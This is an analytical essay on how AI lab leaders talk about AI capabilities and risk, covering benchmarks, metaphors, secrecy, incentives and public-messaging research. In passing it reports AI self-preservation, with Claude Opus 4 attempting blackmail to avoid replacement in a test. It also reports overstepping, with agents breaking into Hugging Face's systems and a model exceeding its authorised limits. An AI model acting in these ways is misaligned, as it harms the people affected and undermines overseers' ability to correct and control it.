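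Part of the reason is how labs train their models. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so a model can practise these tasks repeatedly with instant feedback. There is no such check for whether a condolence letter is good. So a manager who uses AI for emails would see less of the recent progress than a programmer would, even if she paid for the best model.

Other comparisons with people, such as "PhD-level intelligence", mislead for the same reason. Mitchell makes a similar point about the bar exam, whose designers could assume that no candidate had memorised large parts of the internet. That assumption doesn't hold for AI systems, so a pass may not predict the same things about them as it does about a person.

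A lab leader can list tasks and give a model's success rate on each, but she can't say in advance where the next model will fail. Even if she expects it to handle one small company's accounts, she can't honestly promise that it will handle those of another company that keeps its records differently. An honest forecaster therefore has to keep her claims narrow or admit that there will be surprising gaps.

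### A mathematics test that ran out in 14 months

A test is useful only while models fail part of it, which can limit how exactly test scores describe future capabilities. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

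In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model solved 6.3% of the benchmark's Tier 4 problems and that most leading models solved none. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at launch at about 5%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, QbitAI reports, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning scores are too close to the top to tell strong models apart. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* leaderboard lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% by the end of that month.

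The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 others. A faulty problem can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, so the early scores may be slightly too low. But the other 31 problems needed no change, and the models of July 2025 failed nearly all of those too, so most of the rise is real.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in the older scored set, so readers may also suspect that the models had seen the answers. Epoch AI checked this for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The difference was not statistically significant, but cheating would have produced the opposite pattern.

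Mathematicians have already built a harder test, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, from 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), though it scores 97.6% on another test of very hard mathematics. A non-specialist can't tell from either score what the model could do in a hospital or a bank.

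A test can support forecasts until models approach its top score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) reported that the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, but that 57% had been solved at least once by some model. Epoch AI reasoned that if a model can solve a problem once, later models will probably solve it reliably. Measures with no fixed top score, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, stay useful for longer, though testers run short of long tasks too.

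If Altman had predicted in July 2025 that a model would solve nearly all of Tier 4 by September 2026, he would have been specific and right, but most people would have learned almost nothing about how AI might affect them. Insiders can describe progress precisely in terms of their own tests, but it is harder to find a precise measure that also means something to outsiders.

### Words for a mechanism that nobody understands

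Brigitte Nerlich, who studies metaphors in science, compared the vocabularies of AI and genetics in *Sandboxes and moats* (Making Science Public, 2026). A *codon* is a group of three nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, that codes for an amino acid. The term is like a foreign word to a newcomer, but its meaning stays the same once she has learned it. The popular metaphor of a codon as a "three-letter word" also refers to something definite. Geneticists can trace the steps from gene to protein to function, and a metaphor can describe those steps.

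People describe AI with metaphors borrowed from other trades. "Sandbox" and "exploit" come from software engineering, and "moat", a lasting advantage over competitors, comes from business. Nerlich argues that nobody yet understands the inner workings of large AI systems well enough for a metaphor to refer to them. She writes that in AI "the metaphors are the window", whereas in genetics people can use a metaphor to reach a concept and then discard it.

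Lab leaders admit that they don't understand their models. Axios quotes Altman telling a summit in Geneva that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", the problem of working out why a model produces a particular output. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Engineers choose the training data and method, and the abilities then emerge. Nerlich gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found a software bug that experts had missed for 27 years, although nobody had designed it to find bugs.

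Her examples only partly support her conclusion. A sandbox is a barrier that keeps web content away from the rest of a computer, which is as definite as a codon, and she accepts that the engineering terms are plain descriptions once explained. People can also describe what something does without knowing how it works. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered its mechanism, and they could say which pains it relieved and at what dose. But it is much harder to predict what a new model will be able to do without a theory of how it works, so a leader has good reason to be unsure which abilities will appear next.

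### What labs hold back

A more specific explanation of how AI could help someone make a biological weapon is more convincing, but also more useful to anyone who wants to make one. If a lab finds that its model can guide a beginner past a particular difficulty, it can't safely publish what the difficulty was or what the model advised. The same applies to cyberattacks. Security researchers usually keep the details of a flaw private until the software's owner has fixed it, so the public hears that a model found something serious long before anyone can explain what it was.

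Labs also keep commercial secrets. According to The Yale Review, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the company has not revealed the sizes of its more recent models. Epoch AI also keeps most problems in its FrontierMath test private to prevent models from learning the answers, so a reader who wants to know what GPT-6 Astra solved can look at only a few samples.

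Labs have a safety reason to leave out the method for a dangerous procedure, but they could still report test results. For example, a lab could say that 40 untrained volunteers attempted a harmless stand-in for the procedure, and how many succeeded with and without the model. This would show the public how much the model helps while giving a terrorist very little information. Labs also have no safety reason to hide a date or a probability. Commercial secrecy is a better reason to stay silent about an unreleased product than to be vague about a danger the company has chosen to announce.

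### The curse of knowledge

In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber used the phrase "curse of knowledge" to describe how people find it hard to ignore what they know when they predict what less informed people will think.

Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford University, demonstrated the problem in 1990 by asking some people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and others to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners named only 3 out of 120. A tapper hears the melody in her head as she taps and can't easily imagine how the taps sound without it.

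Tapping songs is very different from explaining AI, but in 1999 Pamela Hinds, a researcher at Stanford, found a similar effect with a practical skill. She asked people to predict how long beginners would take to learn to use a mobile phone. Experts underestimated the time more than people with moderate experience did, and techniques meant to correct their estimates helped little.

A lab leader who says "recursive self-improvement" may have a detailed picture in mind, while listeners have only the phrase. This could explain many of the undefined terms in public statements without any bad motive. A company can easily deal with the problem by giving a draft to ten people who don't work in technology and asking them what it means. Lab leaders have been making these statements since 2023, and their companies can afford to test them this way.

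### Precise documents from the same companies

The main objection to this view is that labs already publish precise descriptions. A lab publishes a *system card* with a new model to report how it performed in tests of its abilities and dangers. In a *risk report*, a lab argues from such evidence about how much danger its models pose and whether its safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 shows how exact such a document can be. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers designed the scenario so that the model had little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the new model shared its values. Axios's account of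 the test mentioned the fictional emails but left out the rate and the model's limited options.

Defenders of the labs can reply that system cards are for specialists. The cards run to a hundred pages or more, and outsiders do get lost in this kind of technical writing. Nerlich got stuck on a footnote in Anthropic's technical post on Mythos, about exploits that target "a testing harness mimicking a Firefox 147 content process". She asked Claude to explain it, and after two attempts she had a plain explanation, that the hacks worked on a stripped-down dummy of the Firefox browser without its usual defences. Her difficulty supports the defenders' reply, but a company can still explain its main findings plainly in a chief executive's essay, given that a chatbot can translate a footnote in a minute.

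System cards report test results for existing models, but the public wants to know about later ones. Labs also publish thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a future model dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, included a threshold for recursive self-improvement. One way to cross it is for AI to produce an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. People can argue about how to measure such a step, but the threshold is far more definite than the word "superintelligence".

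The framework doesn't say when OpenAI expects a model to cross the threshold or how likely that is. Nobody knows, because future capabilities really are hard to predict. Risk reports can also be imprecise about probability. In a 2025 pilot report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible, and gave no number.

Even so, a leader who doesn't know the date can restate a published threshold in plain words and give his own rough odds of crossing it by the end of 2028. Amodei could add odds to his botnet warning. Such odds would be rough and might be badly wrong because the subject is difficult, but that difficulty doesn't explain why a company that has already defined a danger for its own staff uses a vaguer term when it warns the public.

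## The view that vagueness and alarm serve the companies

Many critics have a simpler explanation for how lab leaders talk about AI, which is that it benefits their companies. Some say words with both a technical and an everyday meaning let companies impress the public without making a claim that an expert could refute. Others say fear helps sell the product or bring about regulation that hurts competitors. Still others say talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

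These critics often disagree with one another. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, complains that fear has produced too much regulation, whereas Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that fear misdirects regulation.

A warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. A roofer who says a roof is about to collapse may hope to be paid for the repair, but the roof may still be rotten. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) argues that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone. Evidence about motives can help explain why the warnings sound as they do, but it can't show how large the danger is.

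### Words that experts and the public read differently

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that AI researchers and companies benefit from polysemy, the fact that one word can have several related meanings. They call the practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". A researcher gives an everyday word, such as "reasoning", a narrow technical meaning. Journalists, investors and the public hear the everyday meaning and picture a machine that thinks. If a critic objects, the researcher can reply that they meant only the technical one.

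| Word | What most people hear | What the technical term covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Thinking a problem through | Producing intermediate text before the final answer |
| Hallucination | Seeing or hearing something that isn't there | Output that is statistically likely but false |
| Agent | Someone who has intentions and can bear blame | A program that calls a model and other tools in a loop until it meets a stopping condition |
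| Alignment | Harmony between AI and human values | Training a model towards stand-ins for those values, such as people's preferences between answers |

One of their best examples is a paper by Wei and colleagues that helped popularise "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps. The researchers left open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but their title states that the method "Elicits Reasoning", with no quotation marks around the second word. Someone who reads only the title will take away the stronger claim, and the researchers can point to the caveat if anyone complains.

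The habit dates from the start of the field. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, partly to attract attention and money for a summer workshop. In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling such a part G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it understood something.

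LaCroix and colleagues also cite evidence that companies benefit when people know little about AI. Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI, and warned that "efforts to demystify AI may inadvertently reduce its appeal".

LaCroix and colleagues hold speakers responsible because it is easy to foresee that non-experts will misread these words, even if the speaker sincerely means only the technical sense. The charge is easier to support because it doesn't require intent to deceive, but it explains only how a word works and who gains from it, not why Altman or Amodei chose it. The paper is a philosophical analysis and doesn't survey what readers understand or count how often companies retreat to the narrow meaning.

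The charge of glosslighting fits advertising better than it fits the leaders' warnings, because glosslighting requires a narrow definition to fall back on and "superintelligence" doesn't have one. When Amodei writes about a "country of geniuses", he means the grand claim and defends it at length. A narrow description can also mislead. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could accurately be described as programs calling a model in a loop, but that description leaves out that they broke into another company's systems.

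A speech by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, is a closer fit. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature", and many people would take that to mean something alive or conscious. When Clark (2025) published the text in *Import AI 431*, he added a preamble saying that an audience member had asked whether his argument depended on AI systems being self-aware and sentient. He had answered that it did not at all. He is frightened because something complex is happening inside these systems that nobody can fully explain or predict.

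Clark volunteered the clarification and put it above the speech, which would be odd if he wanted people to believe the stronger claim. A critic could still call it a retreat, since the word "creature" spread much further than the preamble. Clark could have avoided the confusion by saying "a system we can't fully explain or predict".

### Fear as a business strategy

Clark posted the speech on 13 October 2025, and Sacks replied on X the next day. He wrote that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

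*Regulatory capture* usually means that an industry gains control of the rules or the agency that should restrain it. In Sacks's version, Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and this eliminates start-ups and open-source competitors. Sacks's opponents also suspect his motives. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called his accusation a "convenient line" for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

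Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026. Amodei replied in a long post on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

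These exemptions seriously weaken the claim about small start-ups, which would mostly escape the rules. Sacks's argument is stronger for a company that is trying to reach the frontier. It would have to pay for the same tests and compliance staff as Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August. Kahn sides with Amodei but grants that big restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with regulation than small restaurants do. He adds that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

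Amodei's later proposal that labs agree on a pace of progress raises a stronger version of the worry. An agreement to slow down could protect whichever companies are ahead when they sign it, which is one reason he needed to ask for an exemption from antitrust law. This does not show that he wants a slowdown for that purpose.

Other critics think the warnings are aimed at customers and investors. "It makes the product seem more powerful," the linguist Emily Bender told The Atlantic after the one-sentence statement on extinction, "so powerful it might eliminate humanity" (*AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*, 2023). According to the article, the warnings also protect companies from blame, because an executive can later say he begged the government to regulate him.

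This charge returned in September 2026 because Anthropic was preparing to go public. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, had just written in a post that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took the post for either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion.

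Eaton (2026), in *If AI is a threat, the tech broligarchs’ psychopathy is a promise*, reports nearly the opposite suspicion about the calls for a slowdown. Investors were putting an estimated $1 trillion a year into an industry with profits in the tens of billions, so some commentators thought a slowdown would give companies time to lower expectations. Eaton writes that it is easier to tell Wall Street you are slowing down to save humanity than to admit that the product may not work as advertised. He says he doesn't know whether the suspicion is correct.

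One reading is that Amodei exaggerates what AI can do to raise the share price, and another is that he is preparing investors for disappointment. Both explain the same essay by self-interest, so the essay can't be good evidence for either. Anthropic also had little need for an excuse for weak sales, because its revenue was running at more than seven times its late-2025 rate. It is also unclear whether fear raises a share price. A warning that AI is immensely powerful might attract investors, but a call for the government to be able to block the next model might put them off.

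### What self-interest and sincere belief each predict

A cynical executive and a frightened one might publish the same warning, so readers can't tell from the warning alone whether it is sincere. An executive who sincerely fears AI, unlike one who uses fear as marketing, would probably have said so before he had a product to sell. He would also sound as worried in private as in public, give something up because of his fear, and keep warning people even when it hurt his business.

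Some people feared AI before there were chatbots to promote. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months, more than a decade ago, with people in San Francisco, London and Oxford who were convinced that AI would probably destroy humanity without very specific safeguards. O'Connell didn't believe them, and AI had little presence in most people's lives at the time.

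Altman was also talking about the danger in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. He told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime, according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*. He may have been joking. The remark shows that he didn't start talking about the danger to sell ChatGPT, though he was already thinking about the business.

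The main account of what executives say in private comes from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If he is right, the public vagueness makes the leaders sound less alarmed than they are, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. However, this is only one man's account, and he didn't name the colleagues he was describing.

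Some people who don't need to sell AI models say much the same about the risks as the people who do. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he won't profit if his warnings raise the company's value. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. He has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, though he also told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

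Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists accept insiders' views too readily because they built the technology, while critics such as Bender end up in the "sceptics box". The article suggests that the industry has come to believe its own myth. That is a good reason to doubt the insiders' estimates, but it also implies that they mean what they say. Newport, a computer scientist, takes a similar position in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doubts that agents built on language models could threaten humanity on their own, and he thinks people such as Altman and Amodei see themselves as prophets.

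The companies' actions are harder to interpret. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it tightened its test environments and monitored its models more closely. Kahn reports that the company also acted because its unreleased model Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under OpenAI's own rules. Reuters reported a larger sacrifice the following month in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

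These decisions slowed OpenAI in a race with competitors. A company would have little reason to accept that delay over a danger it had made up for marketing, so the decisions are good evidence that OpenAI takes some dangers seriously. They are much weaker evidence that its leaders fear human extinction. Any company whose software had just broken into another firm would worry about lawsuits, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a defective product, so OpenAI had reason to hold back even if its leaders had no such fear.

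Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Self-interest predicts this very well, because the promise lasted only until keeping it might have meant falling behind. But a sincere person could do the same if he thought a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead. Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. That is a real sacrifice, though a small one compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thinks researchers could use.

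The evidence therefore rules out the crudest form of the charge, that lab leaders made up the danger to sell chatbots. It can't show how much of what they say comes from fear and how much from ambition. A better test would be whether a lab gave up its lead for safety after its own evaluators told it to stop, but no such case is public.

### The pressure to reassure

Several prominent investors and communications staff want less alarm, which suggests that alarm is not simply good for business. On the same podcast as Sacks in August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. He worried that this was making business difficult for AI companies, since public hostility has fed opposition to new data centres, and he asked Amodei for a more positive message.

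Amodei answered that the industry has "a crisis of trust" that "a glitzy marketing campaign" could not fix. In his view, the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they haven't yet delivered on their big promises, such as curing cancer.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had made a request similar to Baker's in April, after an attack on Altman's home in San Francisco. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate. The authorities found a manifesto that warned of human extinction by AI and threatened murder. In a separate incident, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a sign that read "no data centers".

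Lehane told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He criticised both "doomers" and optimists who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours in a beachside home. He wanted companies to explain why AI will be good for people, their families and society.

Lehane is right that words can have consequences, but two attacks don't show that executives' warnings caused them. Academics and bestselling authors also warn of extinction, and the Indiana note was about data centres. Angelo lists several other sources of anger, including lost jobs, rising electricity bills and dangers to children. He cites an NBC News poll in which 46% of US voters had a negative view of AI and 26% a positive one. Lehane also has a commercial reason to prefer good news.

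His own company didn't follow his advice. Five months later, in September, Altman told the UN Security Council that humanity could lose control of the future. OpenAI had been reassuring people in April, so it doesn't seem to have had a consistent strategy of either reassurance or alarm. Both messages also make people suspicious. People who find today's AI unimpressive doubt the promises, and, as Axios notes, people who hear that future AI could be far more powerful ask why the companies are racing to build it.

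Securities law adds a different pressure. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement describing its business to the regulator. The regulator can treat publicity that raises interest in the shares as an offer. For companies that are not yet public, the regulator's Rule 169 protects routine factual announcements, such as product news for customers, but not forecasts. A 1995 law shields many forecasts by public companies from lawsuits but excludes those made in connection with an IPO.

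A lawyer would therefore probably be more nervous about "our 2027 model will do the work of a junior accountant" than about "AI could be dangerous". This gives a company a reason to be vague while it prepares a share sale. But that reason can't explain the one-sentence statement of 2023, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was about to go public then. It also didn't stop Amodei from publishing his botnet warning, with a date range, just before Anthropic's expected offering.

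The same body of law may offer a way to test whether a lab's warnings are sincere. A prospectus has to describe the main factors that make the shares risky, and buyers can sue if it misleads them or leaves out something important. A reader can compare the lab's prospectus with its chief executive's essays. If the essays warn of losing control of AI and the prospectus mentions only competition and electricity prices, either the essays or the prospectus is misleading.

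### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) objects to a choice between apocalypse and redemption that "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines" while executives get rich. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the same accusation in March 2023 in a statement with Bender and two other researchers. They were replying to an open letter that called for a six-month pause, and they wanted attention on harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power.

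Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told The Atlantic in 2023 that companies were using a "ghost story" to "hijack attention around what is the problem that regulation needs to solve". *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

The accusation depends on the claim that hearing about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

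Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

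The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Worry about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

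In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, this drop fell just short of statistical significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third, larger experiment found a tiny, non-significant change in the opposite direction. The drop may have been due to chance, but critics predicted this effect, and the paper's title is worded more strongly than this result justifies.

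The experiments also can't reproduce the conditions the critics describe. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has heard these warnings for years. The sample came from a paid online panel that was balanced for politics and gender but wasn't a cross-section of the population. The main questions let people worry about everything at once, but a senator who spends an afternoon on a superintelligence hearing can't spend it on a hearing about data centres' electricity demand. Whittaker was talking about which problem regulation is meant to solve, and public ratings can't settle that. To study it, researchers would need to count hearings, bills, research grants and news stories before and after the major warnings.

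The line between present and future harm has also become less clear since 2023, when Whittaker could say that AI was improving only incrementally. The summer's hacking by AI agents harmed people whose data was on the hacked servers, and it is also Amodei's main evidence for a larger harm later. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* treats the hacking as a reason both to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". In that article at least, fear of future AI leads to demands for controls on the companies now.

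The charge about double meanings has the best support of the three, as long as it concerns the effect of the words and not the speaker's intentions. The distraction charge has little support as a claim about public opinion, and nobody has properly tested it as a claim about lawmakers. It is still unclear whether the leaders exaggerate for profit, because their behaviour so far fits both fear and ambition. Self-interest explains the vagueness better than the alarm. A company that never gives a date or a success rate can't miss one, and it gives its shareholders less to sue over, whereas investors and colleagues have pressed the leaders to sound less frightening.

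## Two opposed remedies: start from nearby harms, or state the worst plainly

People who believe the warnings about AI disagree about how to get the public to take them seriously. Some think talk of extinction puts people off, so a speaker should begin with harms close to home, such as a lost job or a child who confides in a chatbot. Others think the warnings fail because speakers soften them, and that anyone who expects AI to kill everyone should say so in those words.

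### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for starting with nearby harms. They take extinction risk seriously and want strong rules on AI. But they think politicians are unlikely to stand up to the technology lobby unless voters push them, and three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement.

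They give three psychological reasons for this. People avoid reminders of their own death. They also underestimate how fast a doubling quantity grows, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself sounds far-fetched. And they engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives, which psychologists call the *self-reference effect*. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine a teenager who would rather talk to a chatbot than to his friends.

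Google searches fit this account. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, but they were low even then. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that search data is only a rough guide to what people care about. A press statement and a boy's death are also very different events, so we can learn little from comparing them about how to word a warning.

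A counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though no such war had happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War, whereas AI had no comparable precedent.

They would therefore link AI to worries people already have. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, but 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI.

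Concern about chatbots and children might also lead to laws that reduce the larger danger. A legislature that wants to prevent suicides linked to chatbots could require companies to test models before release, allow independent audits and protect whistleblowers. These measures would also help against a model that can hack or design a virus. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit it might not happen. Legislators could stop at an age limit for chatbots, which would do nothing about a swarm of hacking agents.

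### What 1,063 Americans chose

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 20 and 21 October 2025 in an online survey of 1,063 people in the United States. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages each time. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

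Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well, with little difference between the three wordings. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk came last.

The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which is slightly too strong. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality, and messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

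The method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, makes people choose between messages instead of rating each one. On an ordinary scale from 1 to 5, many people give nearly everything a 4 or 5, which makes it hard to tell a strong message from a weak one. Each person answered 15 questions with four messages each, so they saw each of the 18 messages about three times. The whole sample judged each message about 3,500 times, which is ample for a reliable ranking.

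A ranking measures relative preference. A message scores zero if people pick it as the best as often as they pick it as the worst. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so unless all 18 messages tie, some must score below zero, however strong they are. Existential risk could come last even if everyone in the survey would sign a petition after reading any of the messages, and it could also come last if nobody would sign anything. In July 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,001 US voters about the Center for AI Safety's statement, and 70% agreed with it. That result is compatible with the ranking, because most people can agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority and still find a message about jobs more compelling.

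MaxDiff also doesn't show whether people believed a message, understood it or remembered it a week later. Nobody in the survey had to sign or write anything. The researchers' focus groups also cast some doubt on the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message about jobs might therefore win the survey but lead people to retrain instead of contacting their representative.

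Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme scored about zero. Different messages about extinction might have done better, though probably not well enough to overtake jobs.

All the authors work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, or try to influence policy: the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They set out to find what would mobilise people, and they recommend more work of the kind they do. But they also say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish for extinction to rank last. A more serious limitation is that the survey took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging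 Face. Only the message tests of 2026 can show whether such events changed the ranking.

### Does the thought of death make people stop listening?

The claim that people avoid reminders of death comes from *terror management theory*. According to this theory, knowing that we will die causes anxiety, and people protect themselves by holding more firmly to their culture and its values. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people will notice a message such as "everyone dies", then become defensive and dismiss it.

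Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, tried to repeat a classic 1994 experiment on the theory with 2,220 participants in 21 laboratories. In the original, Americans who had reflected on their own death showed a stronger preference than a control group for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. About half of the laboratories designed the new experiment with detailed advice from the original researchers and other specialists, and the rest had no expert help, but neither group found the effect. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, analysed the same data in many ways, and most analyses gave evidence against the effect.

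The political climate may explain the failure, since reminders of death might affect patriotism only in certain climates. In a summary of the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff note that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election. One of the original researchers had said they would not run the study at such a time.

The large replication found little sign that reminders of death make people defend their culture, but the theory's claim that such reminders put death in people's minds has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, asked students and other volunteers in 11 countries to write about either their own death or dental pain, then gave some of them words with missing letters to complete. Across 22 laboratories, those who had written about death were more likely to form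 death-related words, such as "coffin" rather than "coffee" from "COFF_ _".

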